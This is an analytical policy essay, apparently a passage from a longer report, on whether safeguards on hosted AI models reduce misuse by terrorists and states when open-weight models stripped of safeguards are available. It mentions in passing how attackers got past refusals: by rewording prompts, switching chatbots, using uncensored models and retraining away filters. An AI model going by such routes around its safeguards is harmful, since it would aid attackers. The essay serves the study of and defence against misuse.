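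None of these studies measures how much a model helps people plan a military operation, run an informant or analyse intercepted messages. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading AI developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, which was on biological weapons planning. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may have run their own trials in secret.

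The biology results are a poor substitute for evidence about intelligence work. Much of that work is reading and writing, so it may be more like the computer problems, on which models helped a lot, than the laboratory work. But analysts are not novices, and nobody can check a forecast about a foreign government against known answers on the day they write it.

A trial of how much a model helps with military planning would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the same fictional crisis to two groups of trained officers, let one group use a model that does not refuse, and have experienced commanders grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. Adding a third group that used a safeguarded version of the same model would show how much the refusals mattered.

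## Whether safeguards on public models help when other models have none

None of those trials followed people who meet a refusal and go looking for another model. An attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can download a model that has had its safeguards removed and answers nearly everything. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online essay, is correct that guardrails like those Anthropic trains into Claude "offer little to no defense" when the model is open. Claude's safeguards may still be worth having if some of the people they stop never find a substitute or find only a worse one.

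Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard formula that helps to separate the issues:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out attacks of equal severity. One percent of them would succeed without a model, and 2 percent would succeed with a good public one. Safeguards on the public model stop 800 of them from using it but fail against the other 200. A model stripped of its safeguards is slightly worse than the public one and gives its users a 1.8 percent chance of success.

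| Situation | Successes with the public model | Successes with a stripped model | Successes with no model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model without safeguards | 1,000 × 2% = 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Safeguards stop 800, and nobody switches | 200 × 2% = 4 | 0 | 800 × 1% = 8 | 12 |
| Half of the 800 switch | 4 | 400 × 1.8% = 7.2 | 400 × 1% = 4 | 15.2 |
| All 800 switch | 4 | 800 × 1.8% = 14.4 | 0 | 18.4 |

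The safeguards prevent eight successful attacks if nobody switches, 4.8 if half do and 1.6 if everyone does. The general rule is:

attacks prevented = people stopped × [(public rate − unaided rate) − share who switch × (stripped rate − unaided rate)]

Safeguards on public models prevent no harm only if everyone switches to a model stripped of safeguards and that model is as good as the public one. The objection that safeguards don't help is right in that case, and it gets stronger as more people switch and the gap in capability narrows.

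The example is too simple in at least two ways. The half of the 800 who switch would probably be the more skilled and persistent ones, who are more likely to succeed with any model, so 15.2 may be too low. The example also leaves out the records that refused requests leave with the provider. If those records led the police to one in ten of the 800 before those people could act, the total in the last row would fall from 18.4 to about 17. The provider would have to notice and report the requests, and the police would have to identify the people who made them.

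### How many people switch

Nobody has measured whether safeguards on public models help when other models have none, but there is some evidence from different groups. Boko Haram's members responded to refusals by rewording their requests, changing accounts or trying another company's chatbot, and apparently never needed a private model. An article in the June 2025 magazine of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan gave supporters similar advice. Its writers worried about surveillance, but according to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, they mostly discussed hosted chatbots and cautiously favoured one of them, Leo, from the privacy-focused browser company Brave.

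*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that people who make sexual images of children, by contrast, prefer open models because they can run them offline, where there is little moderation. Casper also counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism later counted more than 29,000, but it used a different method, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. They do make clear that the supply of such models is not an obstacle to misuse.

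The difference probably comes from what each group needs. A small private image model can produce the illegal material by itself, and hosted services block such material fairly consistently. A bomb-maker needs correct instructions, which a small model may get wrong and a hosted chatbot could often provide. If hosted safeguards improve and small models become more accurate, more attackers will have reason to switch to them.

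For attackers who want the most capable model, the alternative without safeguards is usually several months behind. AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking, so safeguards on the best hosted models, if they work, can delay those attackers by about that long. The benefit lasts indefinitely for people who never switch models.

### A service that already has its own model

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state intelligence service attempts 100 operations and succeeds in 60 using a model it runs itself. If the best public model would do no better, even perfect safeguards on it would prevent none of those successes. If the public model would raise the total to 65, perfect safeguards would prevent five successes, but only until the service's own model caught up.

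In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) considers guardrails "modestly effective" on hosted models. He thinks preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, because they can turn to open models that are already good enough for many purposes. He therefore wants policymakers to concentrate on the harm that follows misuse.

This argument is persuasive when applied to Unit 8200 or China's military. It is much weaker for a case ICCT describes, in which Montreal police arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. Someone like that may not know that models stripped of safeguards exist. Refusals can be worthwhile against such users even if they don't hinder a spy agency.

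Rescorla's argument is also weaker for monitoring than for refusals. The Chinese state-linked group in the 2025 Claude Code campaign got past Claude's refusals, but Anthropic still found the group and warned its victims. But repeated attempts after a refusal are a poor warning sign on their own because, as Rescorla points out, models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which teaches ordinary users to try again.

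### Whether AI changes terrorism or makes it more efficient

The worked example assumes that a model doubles an attack's chance of success and leaves the number and severity of attacks unchanged. Specialists disagree about all three assumptions.

CSIS, an American research institute, expects AI's help with planning to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups with methods that work have little reason to risk new ones. Untrained attackers also fail because of stress, inexperience and poor organisation, which advice from a chatbot can't remove. CSIS therefore predicts a modest increase in the competence of less skilled attackers.

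The Islamic State's experience with car bombs supports this view. Broekaert and Clarke explain that its engineers made the bombs steadily more lethal through trial and error, but quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017 because so many of the engineers had died. A chatbot might have helped their replacements learn faster, but it could not have given them years of practice.

But CSIS accepts that modest gains matter when a capable group already attacks often, and Broekaert and Clarke think small efficiencies can compound into large effects. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* notes that digital technology from the 1990s onwards allowed loose networks to replace tightly knit organisations and operate worldwide. Most of that technology only made communication cheaper, so gains in efficiency may also transform how terrorists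 operate.

Klempner (2026) objects more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*. He argues that a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that leading models are starting to supply the missing expertise. If he is right, even a small increase in ability could have a large effect, because many people who want to kill on that scale currently can't. CSIS would reply that they lack more than expertise. In the laboratory trial, nearly all the novices failed with or without a model, which supports CSIS's view for biology, at least for the models of 2025.

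Kempkey and colleagues take a middle position. They judge that AI help with planning is likely to increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, but they call greater severity a "realistic possibility" because attackers still face physical obstacles. They stress that they are judging the direction of each change, not its size. In the worked example, if easier planning led another 200 people to try, a public model without safeguards would result in 24 successes instead of 20.

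Severity could matter more than either of the other factors. Suppose 19 of 20 successful attacks kill two people each and the other kills 500. A safeguard that stopped only the largest attack would reduce the number of successful attacks by 5 percent but deaths by 93 percent. This is a good reason for developers to put their strictest filters on biology and chemistry. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers severity in more detail, with a six-parameter model that separates factors including the number of actors with the means and intent, their technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic and the number of people who might die.

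Concentrating on the worst cases also risks neglecting conventional attacks. A piece in Breaking Defense urged AI companies to give the two similar weight, which would mean hiring terrorism specialists. A model's help may add little to each conventional attack, but such attacks are common.

### Marginal risk and the American decision to wait

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should judge open models by their marginal risk, given existing defences and how easily people could defend against any new risks. It concludes that existing research was mostly insufficient to establish how much risk open models added.

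*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), one of the studies in dispute, described a hackathon in which participants had one to three hours to plan the release of a pandemic virus with the help of "Spicy", an open model with its safeguards removed. None produced a completely feasible plan, though several made impressive progress. No comparison group used only the internet, so the exercise could not show how much risk the model added. The researchers answered that people routinely use language models for information they could find elsewhere, because a model gathers it in one place and explains it to non-experts. The US Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots later supported that point.

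A model can't give attackers knowledge they already have, and the marginal-risk argument is correct on that point. Its weakness is that it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, even though the evidence is hard to collect and a release can't be undone.

In July 2024, NTIA advised the White House on whether to restrict open model weights. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, including on how long open models took to match closed ones, evaluate that evidence against benchmarks, and keep the option of restricting access. NTIA conceded that proof of a danger might appear only after somebody had developed or released the dangerous model.

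Tracking the lag partly solves that problem. If a dangerous ability usually appears in closed models first, governments have some months to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. Research groups now do some of this monitoring by publishing estimates of the lag, and CAISI helped test Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

Acting on the results has proved harder. Moonshot published K3's weights after the tests, and an American rule could not have bound a company in Beijing, although it might have affected American firms that host the model. The executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary testing. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading models in August but did not release it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what test result, if any, would lead the government to act.

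NTIA's advice to wait was reasonable for the models of 2024. Waiting is harder to defend now that open-weight models can attack weakly defended networks by themselves. But that evidence concerns only hacking, and anyone proposing a restriction would need to show that it could reach the developers releasing such models.

### Whether a small attack would come first

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason to wait. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. At that earlier stage, it predicts, somebody will carry out a small attack with AI's help, and the government will panic and ban everything. The opinion article in Breaking Defense predicts a similar reaction to a major attack, including limits on the distribution of models, and warns that it could be heavy-handed.

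The essay also gives the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly. If attempts happen on average once every five years and models take one year to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous, there is roughly a four in five chance of no attempt during that year, and so no warning. Even a quick ban would leave existing copies in circulation. The essay's argument works better for common crimes such as hacking, where early misuse is almost certain.

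*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others (Belfer Center, October 2026), tries to prepare for the first large attack by studying how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper says he counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI.

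The prediction most relevant to safeguards is that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This seems likely, but it rules out little. It would be wrong if the attackers defeated a well-protected hosted model or used one they had trained privately. After a disaster, almost everyone would call the safeguards that failed poor, so people need to agree beforehand on what counts as poor. If the prediction is right, companies can reduce the risk from closed models by improving their safeguards, but the risk from open-weight models will depend on the people who publish, host or modify them.

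### What open models and defenders' access are worth

Open models have large benefits that the worked example leaves out. NTIA found that they bring less wealthy researchers and companies into AI development and weaken the market power of a few large firms. Rescorla adds that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider with their data and with the answers it returns. Running a model locally reduces this dependence, although the developer could still have trained it to behave maliciously. He therefore considers it critical that trusted developers offer open models as well as hosted ones. If they stopped, many users would get their models from other developers.

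Defenders also need models that will discuss attacks. A security team has to examine malicious code and a police analyst has to read extremist material, and a safeguarded model may refuse to help with either. Verified access to a hosted model solves this for some defenders, but not for a small organisation that can't get approval or an investigator who can't send evidence to an outside company.

The example gives a rough estimate of the security benefit open models would need to provide. There were 15.2 successful attacks when stripped models were available and half of the blocked attackers switched to them, compared with 12 when nobody had a stripped model. To make up the difference, open models would have to help defenders prevent about a fifth of those 15.2 attacks. That might be possible in software security, because one repair can protect millions of people. It seems less likely for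 attacks with knives or bombs. A decision about open weights also has to take into account their medical, scientific and commercial benefits.

### Which remedies affect which attackers

Governments and companies have four other ways to reduce harm, and most of them work better against amateurs than against states. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has compared the four directly.

| Remedy | Lone attacker | Armed group | State service |
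|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Useful if the developer then delays or changes the model | Useful on the same condition | Little effect if it has its own model |
| Duties on hosting companies | Strong for large models, weak for those that fit on a laptop | Moderate, since it can look for a careless host | Very little |
| Filtering training data | Strong for specialised weapons knowledge | Moderate, since experts can supply what is missing | Little, since it can retrain the model |
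| Controls on physical materials | Strong for explosives and biological weapons | Moderate, since it may smuggle or capture supplies | Little |

Testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, and proposes releasing a model in tiers, with more openness as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. A sensible test of an open-weight model would include trying to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Guardrails Under Test* raises the harder question of whether a developer should release a dangerous model at all if its guardrails are weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is open to mandatory testing before deployment but that the "right version matters a lot" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*).

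Duties on hosting companies would cover both sites that distribute model weights and companies that run models for customers. The sites could remove models advertised as uncensored, but this would mostly inconvenience casual users because copies would remain elsewhere. Companies that run models could filter and monitor customers' requests. This looks more promising for very large models, because few attackers can run one without a host. It would not have affected CopyCop, whose model fitted on an ordinary computer.

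Filtering training data still offers some protection after a model's release, but Casper reports that current methods withstand only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. That may stop an amateur, but a funded team could continue for thousands of steps. Filtering suits subjects whose dangerous knowledge is specialised, but Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests it does much less to prevent hacking.

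Controls on materials, such as checks on people who buy explosive ingredients or order genetic sequences, work regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. They are the best example of Rescorla's advice to concentrate on what happens after misuse. They can't stop a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign, and attackers can avoid them by using ordinary goods. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, Kempkey and colleagues report, and up to that point human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, had spread from war zones.
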